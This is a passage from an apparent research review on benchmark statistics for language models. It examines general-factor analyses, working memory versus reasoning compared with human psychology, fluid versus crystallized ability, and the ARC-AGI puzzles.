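Fitting straight lines may also leave some of the date trend in the residuals. Krakauer found that the best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond followed S-shaped curves that levelled off at 94% and 92%. If progress on several tests slows at about the same time, models from that time will lie above the line on all of them, and their residuals will correlate for that reason alone.

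In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) ran a larger test of the same kind with 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting). Zhu extracted three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation they captured together. Removing the date trend lowered this share to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so there may have been no drop. Parallel analysis supported a single factor before and after the adjustment.

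The share is also sensitive to how it is calculated. When Zhu used the models' ranks instead of their scores, the unadjusted share rose from 74.5% to 94.5%, a bigger change than removing the date trend made. With only one configuration per base model, the unadjusted share was 90.2%, and adjustment lowered it by 24.1 points.

Zhu points out that the date trend includes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods. Removing the trend therefore changes the question to whether models of the same age differ on a general factor, rather than correcting an error in the scores.

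### Comparing models from the same period

Krakauer also analysed models separately by period, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

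Krakauer interprets these figures as showing that a general factor strengthened and then weakened. On this account, the factor was strongest while every developer was training bigger versions of much the same model, and it weakened when some developers turned to specialised designs and to models that reason at length before answering.

The last row supports little of this. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. If scores are normally distributed, the correlation between two unrelated tests across four models is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so random scores would give the first component more than half of the variation on average. In Krakauer's check with random data, the first component exceeded 64% about one time in twenty with seven models and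 four tests. With four models it would do so more often. The 64% is therefore compatible with no general factor, and it hardly rules out a strong one. Krakauer accepts that four models can't confirm a change.

Krakauer also notes that the second component in this period had a size of 1.88, above the threshold of 1 set by Kaiser's rule. The calculation standardised the scores using four models and then divided by three, which inflated the figure by a third. Four models could easily produce the correct value, about 1.41, by chance.

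A better comparison uses all five benchmarks and seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, which corresponds to the average correlation falling from about 0.90 to 0.71. With seven models, the 95% interval for a single correlation of 0.90 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and for 0.71 from −0.09 to 0.95. Averaging the ten correlations narrows these intervals only a little, since they all come from the same seven models.

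Krakauer argues that this fall can't be due to the date trend, because models within a period appeared only a few months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, long enough for scores on MATH to rise by more than 30 points at the fitted rate. Ordinary progress may therefore account for some of that period's 92%. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which narrows the range of scores and so tends to lower correlations. The general factor may have weakened in 2024, but these data can't establish that it did.

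The direction of the first component changed little. Adding DeepSeek V3 to the sample turned it by 6.4 degrees, so the old and new weights have a cosine of 0.994, where 1 means identical. Krakauer calls this turn "The Great Rotation" and connects it with models handing work over to tools. Leaving DeepSeek V3 out of the final sample turned the component by 5.6 degrees, so the rotation mostly reflects one unusual model.

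### Correlations after removing the general factor

Krakauer looked for specialised abilities by subtracting the first component from the five benchmark scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer concluded that the general factor hides trade-offs, such as one between knowledge and programming.

The negative average is a result of the subtraction. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average from its five standardised scores. Every model's five residuals then add up to zero, and the variance of their sum is zero too. For $k$ tests whose residuals have variance $\sigma^2$ and average covariance $c$:

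$$k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\,c = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{c}{\sigma^2} = -\frac{1}{k-1}$$

With five tests, the average correlation must be about −0.25, whatever the tests measure. The same pattern would appear if a school restated each pupil's grades relative to that pupil's own average. A pupil above their average in mathematics would have to be below it in something else, even if learning mathematics helped with every other subject.

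With four tests, the forced average correlation is about −0.33. Krakauer found that four of the six benchmark pairs kept the same sign in both middle periods, and took this as evidence of a genuine trade-off. All four correlations were negative, as expected from the arithmetic.

Individual pairs can still be informative if their correlations are far from the forced average. After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, and GSM8K and GPQA Diamond at −0.80. The date-adjusted scores, which don't have this constraint, show the same pattern, with correlations of 0.86, 0.90 and 0.47 for the same three pairs, in the same order. They come from the same 19 models, so they aren't an independent confirmation.

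Dividing the models by period gives a slightly stricter test. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond stayed almost the same, at −0.74 and −0.77. The contrast between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond is the best supported of these findings, but it is small. The second component accounted for only about 7% of the variation, and parallel analysis did not support it.

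Even this contrast may come from differences in difficulty rather than separate abilities. GSM8K is school arithmetic, yet it groups with programming rather than with MATH. MATH and GPQA Diamond are alike in that models found both hard. For example, three models equally spaced along a single ability might score 40, 85 and 95 on an easy test and 5, 25 and 80 on a hard one. If we fit a straight line to each test, the middle model is 12 points above the line on the easy test and 12 below it on the hard one. The residuals on the two tests are perfectly negatively correlated, even though both tests measure the same ability.

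### Removing model size

Holding size constant does not hold release date constant. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimated the score that the top 2% of models with 13 billion parameters could reach on a set of hard mathematics problems. The estimate was 3% for the oldest models in the data and 94% for the newest.

Kearns used the second Open LLM Leaderboard to study how model size affects scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Removing incomplete records left 4,395 models. For each task, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to predict scores from the logarithm of parameter count. Size accounted for only 12% of the variation in scores on Web of Lies, a logic task, but 52% on Ruin Names, a task about humorous misspellings.

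When Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. The formula from the start of this section gives the same fall if size explains about 31% of the variation in a typical task. Size would then account for roughly half of the original correlation. This is approximate because Kearns used curves and rank correlations. The first component's share fell from 62% to 49%, so a large general dimension remained among models of equal size. Some of it presumably reflects release date, which Kearns did not remove.

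The effect of size may also depend on the tasks and the method. Maimon and colleagues report that extra parameters made little difference to seven of their eight factors.

### The structured capabilities approach

Size doesn't appear in an ordinary factor model, so its influence on many tests can look like an ability. Kearns's structured capabilities approach makes size one of the things that determine a model's abilities, and makes the abilities, with some error, determine its scores. *Sloth* (2024) had already treated skills as a function of computing resources. For a model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters, Kearns's equations amount to:

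$$F_j = w \log n_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad B'_j = L F_j + e_j$$

$F_j$ is the model's list of abilities, and $w$ contains the rate at which each rises with the logarithm of size. $\varepsilon_j$ is the part of the abilities that size doesn't explain. $L$ contains the loadings, and $e_j$ the errors specific to each task. $B'_j$ contains the model's scores after a transformation:

$$B' = \beta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{B - c}{1 - B}\right)$$

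Here $B$ is the proportion of correct answers, $c$ is the proportion a model would get right by guessing, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each task. The transformation stretches the top of the scale, where each further point is harder to gain. On a task with two options, raising accuracy from 75% to 95% adds 2.2 to the logarithm, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds another 1.7.

Kearns compared four five-factor models, using either raw or transformed scores and either including or omitting model size. With raw scores and size omitted, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. With transformed scores and size included, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was illusory, a proxy for size, and that the general factor Ilić and Gignac reported probably was too.

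Kearns's other results contradict this explanation. With the transformation but without size, the largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%, so the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. Zhu originally attributed the fall from 72% to 41% to correcting for size, and used it to set a threshold in advance for the date adjustment, but later acknowledged that this was a mistake. The split also doesn't rule out a general factor, because Kearns allowed the five factors to correlate, and correlated factors can have a general factor above them.

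Adding size had mixed effects on fit. On the transformed scores, the RMSEA worsened slightly, from 0.062 to 0.068, but the Akaike information criterion improved from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). This criterion improves when a factor model makes the observed scores more likely and worsens with each extra parameter. Since size helps to predict scores, including it should make them more likely, whether or not size explains why the abilities correlate.

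Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict performance on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities related to the omitted task, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Kearns compared these predictions with those based on principal components, as in earlier work on predicting benchmark scores, and those based on model size alone.

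| Method | Average squared error for the top 20% of models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured approach beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference came from a single task, Temporal Sequences. A paired test suits the data better because both methods predicted the same tasks, and it gives a p-value of about 0.18. Kearns did not include an ordinary factor model in this comparison, so the results can't show whether adding model size to such a model improves its predictions.

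The advantage over size alone is much clearer, since the structured approach had the smaller error on all 19 tasks. A model's results on other tasks evidently contain information that its parameter count does not. Zhu found the same with release date included. When predicting four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, release date and size together explained 46% of the variation, while a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because Zhu had poor information about size, as developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts.

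*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how abilities correlate after accounting for size. It divides each ability into a part that depends on model size and the amount of training text, and a part shared by all members of a model family. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 285 models from 170 families, with fine-tuned versions counted as separate families. The paper defines four abilities, each tied to one benchmark. The family parts for logical puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) correlated at more than 0.5 with those for mathematics and for common sense. So families that do better in one ability than their size and training text would predict tend to do so in others, although this may be because newer families are better at all of them.

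Only Zhu controlled for release date together with a measure of scale, using 58 configurations with known training compute. Controlling for date alone lowered the first factor's share of the variation by 16.5 points, while controlling for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. The second drop can be smaller because controlling for compute also removes variation from the other factors. Neither figure is precise with so few configurations, but the first factor's share should have fallen much further if date and compute were all that the benchmarks had in common.

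## Working memory and its link to reasoning

Even if there is a general factor across benchmarks, two particular abilities may not correlate in language models as they do in people. Working memory and reasoning are a good pair to test because they correlate strongly in people, and psychologists have measured that correlation many times.

### The relation in people

Patrick Kyllonen and Raymond Christal described four studies, with 2,144 participants in total, in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990). After correcting for measurement error, they estimated that reasoning ability and working-memory capacity correlate at 0.80 to 0.90.

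In 1999, Randall Engle and colleagues compared two kinds of memory test. In a simple span test, people repeat a list of words or digits. A complex span test adds a second task, such as checking a sum before each word. After the researchers controlled for what the two kinds of test share, only complex spans still predicted fluid reasoning. But Unsworth and Engle reanalysed the main datasets in *On the Division of Short-Term and Working Memory* and concluded that simple and complex spans largely measure the same processes, so the distinction may be less sharp than the 1999 result suggests.

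Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Mary Boyle argued in 2005 that psychologists had overestimated how closely working memory and reasoning are related. Their average correlation, the 0.48 that Hagemann and colleagues cite, implies that the two share less than a quarter of their variance (0.48² = 0.23). Critics reanalysed 14 datasets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72, or about half the variance. Much of the disagreement is about measurement error, which lowers correlations between single tests but not between factors. In one study, a standard reasoning test and a memory span test correlated at only 0.24. Researchers who give language models one test of each ability should therefore expect a correlation well below 0.72, even if the human relation holds perfectly in the models.

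Psychologists usually explain the relation between working memory and reasoning by limited capacity, control of attention, or both. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, people see a grid of patterns with one missing and work out which pattern completes it. They need capacity to remember the rules they have found while they test new ones, and control of attention to ignore irrelevant features and drop ideas that fail. *Working memory capacity as a unitary attentional construct*, a talk from Engle's laboratory, notes that verbal memory spans also predict non-verbal reasoning.

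The psychologist Adam Chuderski found that working memory and Raven's scores correlate more strongly when people take the Raven's test under time pressure, according to Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*. People with more time seem to depend less on their working memory.

If limited storage explains why working memory is linked to reasoning in people, the link could disappear in language models. A model has access to its whole prompt each time it produces a word, so the rules of a puzzle can remain available when a person might forget them. If control of attention explains the link, models that are better at ignoring irrelevant text should still be better at reasoning.

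### What working memory could be in a language model

At least four properties of a language model could be called its working memory. One is the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. Another is binding capacity, the number of associations, such as which person has which job, that it can recall without mixing them up. A third is its ability to track changing facts without writing anything down. The fourth is its written reasoning, which is more like notes on paper than memory in the head. Experiments show that a model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

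Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of names, each paired with a task, and then asked which task went with one of the names. They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which a model's accuracy had fallen halfway from its single-pair level to chance. Among 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity rose with size to the power of 0.82, so a model ten times larger would have about 6.6 times the capacity.

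In some families, size did not reliably predict binding capacity. In a wider set of models, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia lost track at four pairs and a 410-million-parameter Pythia at three, while a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters reached the test's maximum of 24. Binding capacity also differs from resistance to distraction. When Ravulapalli and Chadha put 256 tokens of unrelated text between a list of eight pairs and the question, accuracy fell to between 10% and 31% in all eight models tested, and models with higher capacity did not consistently lose less.

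*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested whether outdated information distracts models. The prompts repeatedly updated the entries for 46 categories in random order. For example, the entry for "visual art" might change from Pollock to Basquiat. The models then had to give the latest entry in every category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling, and most errors were old entries. Telling the models to ignore earlier entries hardly helped. People also give old entries by mistake, but their recall levels off after a certain amount of interference.

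Across 30 open models, size predicted resistance to this interference (p = 0.005), but context window length did not (p = 0.89). In another experiment, the prompt stayed the same length and only the number of categories in the question changed. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% when it had to report all 46. Some of that drop may come from having to write a much longer answer.

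### Keeping track without writing

*WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can follow a series of changes without writing out the steps. In one problem, Leo starts with 15 points, Carol gives him 2, and he then loses 2 and later 3 more. The correct answer is 12. The main test had 60 such problems with three to seven changes each. Models had to answer with a single number, and their output was limited to 16 tokens.

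The 18 models were right 31.7% of the time, although they solved 84.9% of problems with a single change. No model exceeded 10% on series of 50 or more changes. When Hou and colleagues let the models write out their steps, accuracy on the original 60 problems rose to 88.0%. Falcon3-10B solved 20 problems without written steps and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 56, but both solved all 60 with them. How well a model tracks changes without written steps is therefore a poor guide to how well it does with them.

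Some low scores came from the answer format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 in the main test because it reached the token limit on every problem. When the limit was raised to 512 tokens, with the same instructions, its final number was right on all 60. A score of zero from a person who understood the questions would suggest a severe memory problem, but here it mostly shows that the model didn't give a short answer when told to.

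Misunderstanding the instructions can also look like poor memory. In the *n*-back task, people see letters one at a time and say whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. Dongyu Gong and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3.5 performed much worse as *n* rose from 1 to 3, and concluded that its working memory was limited to about three items, much like a person's.

Hu and Lewis (2024) checked this in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* by having eight models name the earlier letter before they answered. Naming the letter is more informative than the answer alone because only 8 of the 24 letters in each sequence were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would be right 67% of the time.

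All eight models were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, the weakest, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the correct letter only 9% of the time, because it kept doing the 1-back task, comparing each letter with the one just before it. Gemma 2 27B, which performed about as well as GPT-3.5, started correctly but drifted to the 1-back task about halfway through. If a person did this, a psychologist would suspect that they had misunderstood or lost track of the instructions, and would not use the score to estimate their memory.

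The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the correct letter 99% of the time at 2-back and 57% at 10-back. Worked examples of the easier versions raised its 10-back score to 72%, so even the 57% depended partly on how well Hu and Lewis had explained the task.

### Memory span and control of attention

People need both storage and executive functions to use their working memory well. Executive functions are the processes that keep attention on a goal, switch between rules and suppress automatic responses. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) tested storage and executive functions in six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, using 30 versions of the prompts.

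| Test | What the test-taker does | Six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Repeats digits in order | 99–100% correct with 50 digits | Can manage about 7 digits |
| Backward digit span | Repeats digits in reverse | 0–83% correct with 15 digits | Can manage about 5 digits |
| Operation span | Remembers items while checking sums | 92–99% | About 53% |
| Card sorting | Works out a sorting rule from feedback and notices when it changes | 12–32% with the human instructions | 77% |
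| Flanker task, conflicting letters | Responds to the middle letter of a row and ignores the others | About 40–60% | 93–96% |

The models' memory spans were far longer than people's, but reversing a list was much harder for them than repeating it. Their card-sorting scores were no better than chance, which was about a third because there were three possible rules and no ambiguous cards. Advice on strategy raised the best score to 52%. De Langis and colleagues concluded that weak control, rather than limited memory, holds these models back.

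Written reasoning improved control on the flanker task, but not reliably on card sorting. When the flanker letters conflicted, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason before answering scored 91%, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. A model that can do a short version of a task can also fail at a longer one. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's letters and ignore the colour the word names. In a study using this task, reported by Neuroscience News in June 2026, GPT-4o was right 91% of the time on very short lists but only 15% on lists of 40 words.

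Newer models do better at card sorting than those de Langis and colleagues tested, so the very low scores in that study don't apply to language models in general. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* compared ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with small groups of people on Raven's matrices, spatial working memory and card sorting. Card sorting was the models' best task relative to people, and several models scored in the human range on it.

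In the spatial memory task, the test-taker opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The score is the proportion of tokens found, reduced for every avoidable mistake. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see all their earlier moves, so remembering those moves was evidently their main difficulty. The models always saw their earlier moves, so the task measured whether they could use that information rather than remember it.

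With written descriptions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00 on the hard version, and the weakest of the ten models scored 0.54. With pictures alone, six of the ten scored below 0.03. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 with pictures and text, although the text added no information. Some failures had nothing to do with memory. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast named nonexistent boxes in about 100 of its 144 guesses on the hard picture version.

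### Whether memory and reasoning correlate across models

These experiments mostly compare average scores, which can't show whether models with better memory also reason better. Even if models scored higher than people on every memory test and lower on every reasoning test, the models with the best memory could still be the best at reasoning.

| Study | Models | Memory measure | Test of reasoning | What the study relates across models |
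|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Lewis | 8 | *n*-back | None | No pair of abilities |
| Wang and Sun | 30 | Resistance to outdated entries | None | Memory and model size |
| de Langis and colleagues | 6 | Spans and *n*-back | None, but two tests of control | Memory and model size |
| Hou and colleagues | 18 | Tracking changes without writing | None | Memory and tool use |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | 11 in the main analysis | Recall of pairs | None | Memory and model size |
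| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 10 | Spatial working memory | Raven's matrices | Each test and other benchmarks |

Only the last of these studies gave the same models a memory test and a reasoning test. The correlations calculated from its published scores for ten models are 0.36 between Raven's picture puzzles and spatial memory for pictures (averaged over the easy and hard versions), and −0.14 between Raven's and the hard text version of the memory test. With so few models, the 95% intervals are wide, running from −0.35 to 0.81 and from −0.71 to 0.53. Both include zero and the average human correlation of 0.48, so the data can't show whether the human relation holds.

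It is also unclear whether the spatial task measures the same thing as other memory tests. Scores on the hard text version correlated at only 0.43 with scores on a long-document question-answering test, chosen because it seemed to make similar demands. A correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with ten models. Without stronger evidence that the tests measure the same thing, a weak correlation between the spatial task and reasoning would be hard to interpret.

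In people, working memory and cognitive control are correlated. De Langis and colleagues found no such relation in language models, but the models' scores don't rule one out. Backward digit span is the memory test that best separates the six models. Its correlation with card sorting is positive under all three prompts: 0.32 with the human instructions, 0.74 with added advice on strategy, and 0.32 when the prompt also has headings. With six models, though, even 0.74 could be due to chance.

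Hou and colleagues compared their memory measure, tracking changes without writing, with a public benchmark of tool use. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. The memory measure correlated with tool use at 0.45, compared with 0.72 for single-step arithmetic. The difference could be due to chance, but the result gives no reason to think that working memory matters for tool use beyond what single-step arithmetic already measures.

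None of these studies controls for general capability before relating memory to another ability, so model size could be the cause of any correlation. De Langis and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between size and average memory span, and Burnell and colleagues found one of 0.51 between size and reasoning in a different set of models. If both figures held in a single sample and size were the only link, memory and reasoning would correlate at 0.82 × 0.51, or about 0.42, which is close to the human correlation of 0.48.

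A partial correlation shows what would remain after removing size:

$$r_{MR\cdot S} = \frac{r_{MR} - r_{MS}\,r_{RS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{MS}^2)(1-r_{RS}^2)}}$$

Here $M$ is memory, $R$ is reasoning and $S$ is size. If memory and reasoning correlated at 0.48 across models, controlling for size would reduce the correlation to 0.13. The same formula can control for a general factor instead of size, if the researcher estimates that factor from other tests.

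The human figures of 0.48 and 0.72 include whatever part of the relation comes from general ability, so a first comparison of models with people should leave general capability in. Someone who wants to know whether working memory has its own link to reasoning needs to remove general capability.

### Models that reason well but score low on memory

Qwen3-VL-235B shows the mismatch that would worry a psychologist. It scored highest of the ten models on Raven's picture puzzles, at 49%, but only 0.03 on the easy picture version of the spatial memory task. It scored a perfect 1.00 on the easy version in words, which required the same kind of information about earlier moves. Its low score on the picture version therefore reflects trouble with the pictures of the boxes rather than a general inability to keep track of them.

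Even valid reasoning and memory scores from one model couldn't refute the correlation found in humans, because plenty of people also score high in reasoning and low in memory. Suppose that single tests of the two abilities correlate at 0.48 and that scores follow a normal distribution. People who score two standard deviations above the mean in reasoning will average 0.96 standard deviations above the mean in memory, with a standard deviation of 0.88. About one in seven of them will have a below-average memory score. If the correlation is 0.72, as it is between factors, about one in fifty will.

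Researchers also have to decide what counts as a low score. A model that repeats 50 digits has an excellent memory by human standards, but an unremarkable one if every other model can do the same. The human correlation between working memory and reasoning is based on how people compare with other people, so the equivalent for models is based on how they compare with other models.

The conditions of the two tests also have to match. If a model can write thousands of words while it reasons but must answer the memory test with a single number, this is like giving people unlimited scrap paper for a reasoning test and none for a memory test. Chuderski's finding suggests that the relation between working memory and reasoning would weaken in people too if they had that much help with reasoning. A mismatch between a model's memory and reasoning scores under these conditions is compatible with the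 human theory, at least the version that emphasises limited capacity.

Most of the low memory scores in these experiments therefore more likely reflect something other than memory, such as trouble reading pictures, following a format or understanding the instructions. The interference that Wang and Sun found is harder to explain this way, because it appeared in every model they tested and persisted even after they checked that the models understood the task. It may be a real limit on memory, but the study doesn't show whether the models most prone to it are also worse at reasoning.

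To show convincingly that language models depart from the human pattern, a study would need several memory tests whose results agree and a reasoning test given under the same output limits. It would also need about 32 unrelated models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.48, and more if many of the models belong to the same families. If such a study still found a correlation near zero, it would be reasonable to conclude that working memory and reasoning are not related in those models the way they are in people.

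## Fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge

People who reason well also tend to know more, but psychologists treat fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge as separate abilities. The difference is especially important for language models, because a model trained on a vast amount of text may recall an answer that a person would have to work out.

### Two abilities that age differently

The psychologist Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman, argued that the general factor is two factors. For *Theory of Fluid and Crystallized Intelligence* (1963), he gave schoolchildren of about 13 a range of tests and found two broad, positively correlated factors, one covering puzzles that require little schooling and the other covering vocabulary and other learned skills.

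Cattell explained this correlation by proposing that children invest their fluid reasoning in learning, so those who reason better learn more from the same lessons. Knowledge also depends on schooling, interest and time, which keeps the correlation below 1. If Cattell was right, children with better fluid reasoning should later gain more knowledge. Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle tested this in 2004 with data from 672 people between childhood and early adulthood. Fluid reasoning didn't predict later growth in a standard measure of acquired knowledge, but it did predict growth in school achievement, so the support for Cattell's explanation is mixed.

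The best evidence that the two abilities are separate comes from ageing. On average, fluid reasoning declines from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge keep growing into the sixties, which would be hard to explain if they were a single ability. But the two are still connected in individuals. In 2022, Elliot Tucker-Drob and colleagues reported from two large long-term studies that the people who lost the most fluid ability tended to gain the least knowledge, or even to lose some.

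### What counts as new for a language model

A psychologist can guess what a 13-year-old has been taught and write puzzles unlike any of it. Writing such puzzles to test a language model is much harder, because the training data are vast and developers often don't disclose them. The same puzzle could require fluid reasoning from one model but only recall from another that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles.

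Models don't age either. A finished model's parameters stay the same unless a developer changes them, so nothing corresponds directly to the decline of reasoning in older people. The nearest substitute is to compare generations of models. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that scores on most benchmarks rose between 2019 and 2024 as developers increased training data and computing power. Scores on the foundation's first set of grid puzzles stayed low until models began to reason at length before answering. Knowledge and puzzle-solving therefore improved at different times, which is some evidence that they are separate in models too.

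*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) noted that models scored above 90% on many subjects in MMLU but below 20% on the second set of grid puzzles, and concluded that knowledge and fluid reasoning are "orthogonal challenges". Newer models have since scored above 20% on the puzzles, but the inference was wrong anyway, because a gap between average scores doesn't show whether the two abilities are correlated.

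### Intelligence or achievement

Ilić and Gignac ask in their paper's title whether the general factor in benchmark scores indicates artificial general intelligence or achievement. Gignac and Eva Szodorai had earlier defined artificial intelligence as the capacity to complete *novel* tasks. By that definition, a model that does well because it was trained on similar material shows achievement, like a student who has prepared for an exam.

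Several findings favour the achievement interpretation. Ilić and Gignac found a factor for knowledge and reading but none for fluid reasoning. A mathematics score that included algebra and statistics had the highest loading on the general factor. They also mention that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new situations and make some errors that even people of low ability easily avoid.

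The correlations in language models resemble those in people, which is the evidence for the intelligence interpretation. Reading and knowledge are hard to separate in people too. The two factors correlated at 0.91 in one study of 6,701 schoolchildren. Arithmetic is among the best indicators of the human general factor. Some psychologists consider fluid reasoning almost identical to that factor, in which case a separate fluid factor shouldn't appear. Ilić and Gignac don't rely on this argument, because they rate their own fluid reasoning tests as acceptable at best. None of those tests used picture puzzles like Raven's.

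Ilić and Gignac also discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson computer won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Experts would write a new set of intelligence tests, and a computer would have to take them without any data or programs added for the purpose. They suggest that language models partly meet this standard, because researchers know they shouldn't train a model on the tests used to evaluate it. This argument is weak because developers can train on very similar questions without using the test itself.

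The general factor can't show which reading is correct, because both predict one. School exam results, for example, correlate positively even though the exams require learning. Deciding between the readings requires tasks on which learning helps little.

### Tests that try to exclude knowledge

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) presents such tasks. They use logic with meaningless symbols, so knowing facts about the world doesn't help. A model has to write, check or repair a proof in a very simple formal language, and a program finds the first real error.

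The results differed from those on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, where OpenAI's o4-mini got 99.5%, slightly more than the company's o3. On the proof tasks, o4-mini consistently placed in the bottom half of 24 models, and in one set of tasks it scored 6% to o3's 22%. This reversal suggests that the exam and the proofs measure partly different things, though comparing two models can't show what those things are.

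Arkoudas and Batzoglou classify their tasks as tests of fluid intelligence, but their definition of acquired knowledge includes problem-solving methods learned through instruction, and any large collection of text contains logic textbooks. Using meaningless symbols rules out recalling facts, but models could still recall proof strategies. The strongest models now do well on several of the easier tasks but are still far from solving the hardest ones.

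### Altered problems and the dispute over analogies

Another approach is to change a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong but the reasoning stays the same. In base nine, for example, 25 + 38 is 64, not 63. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), researchers at MIT and Boston University gave GPT-4 and other models 11 tasks in normal and altered forms. The models often did better than chance on the altered forms but much worse than on the normal ones, so their skill depended partly on familiar conditions.

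In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their analogy problems. In one type, the task was to work out what "i j k l" should become if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell responded in 2024 by testing versions of these letter problems that used a reordered alphabet, shown in the prompt, or symbols instead of letters. People still did well, but the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply.

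Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require a model to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which GPT-4 did badly. When they let it write and run code to count, it performed about as well as people. This makes it more likely that GPT-4 could find the analogy. But the models evidently relied on knowing the ordinary alphabet in a way that people did not.

Familiar material helps people reason too. In a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox, about three-quarters of students worked out which cards to turn over to check a rule about the drinking age, but almost none did so for a rule of the same form about letters and numbers. So a drop in accuracy on altered problems doesn't prove that a model isn't reasoning. Comparing models with people on the same altered problems, as Lewis and Mitchell did, is more informative.

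These results come from models now several generations old. Thomas McCoy and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, was much better than its predecessors at unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1 still did better when the task or the answer was common.

### The ARC puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, are the best-known attempt to measure fluid reasoning in AI. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. People average about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first version and about 300 in the second.

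Early language models scored far below people. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* that GPT-4o solved 19 of 100 puzzles from the first version, on which people average about 75%. They then wrote puzzles with only one operation each. GPT-4o solved 98% of those that required recolouring a shape, but only 13% of those that required moving one. It did better on smaller grids, even when the rule was the same.

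In their description of ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% in May 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to an ARC Prize announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten test players could finish it, so its statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that every person can solve them all.

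The score also depends on the number of actions a player takes. For each completed level it is:

$$S = \left(\frac{\text{actions in the human baseline}}{\text{actions the model took}}\right)^2$$

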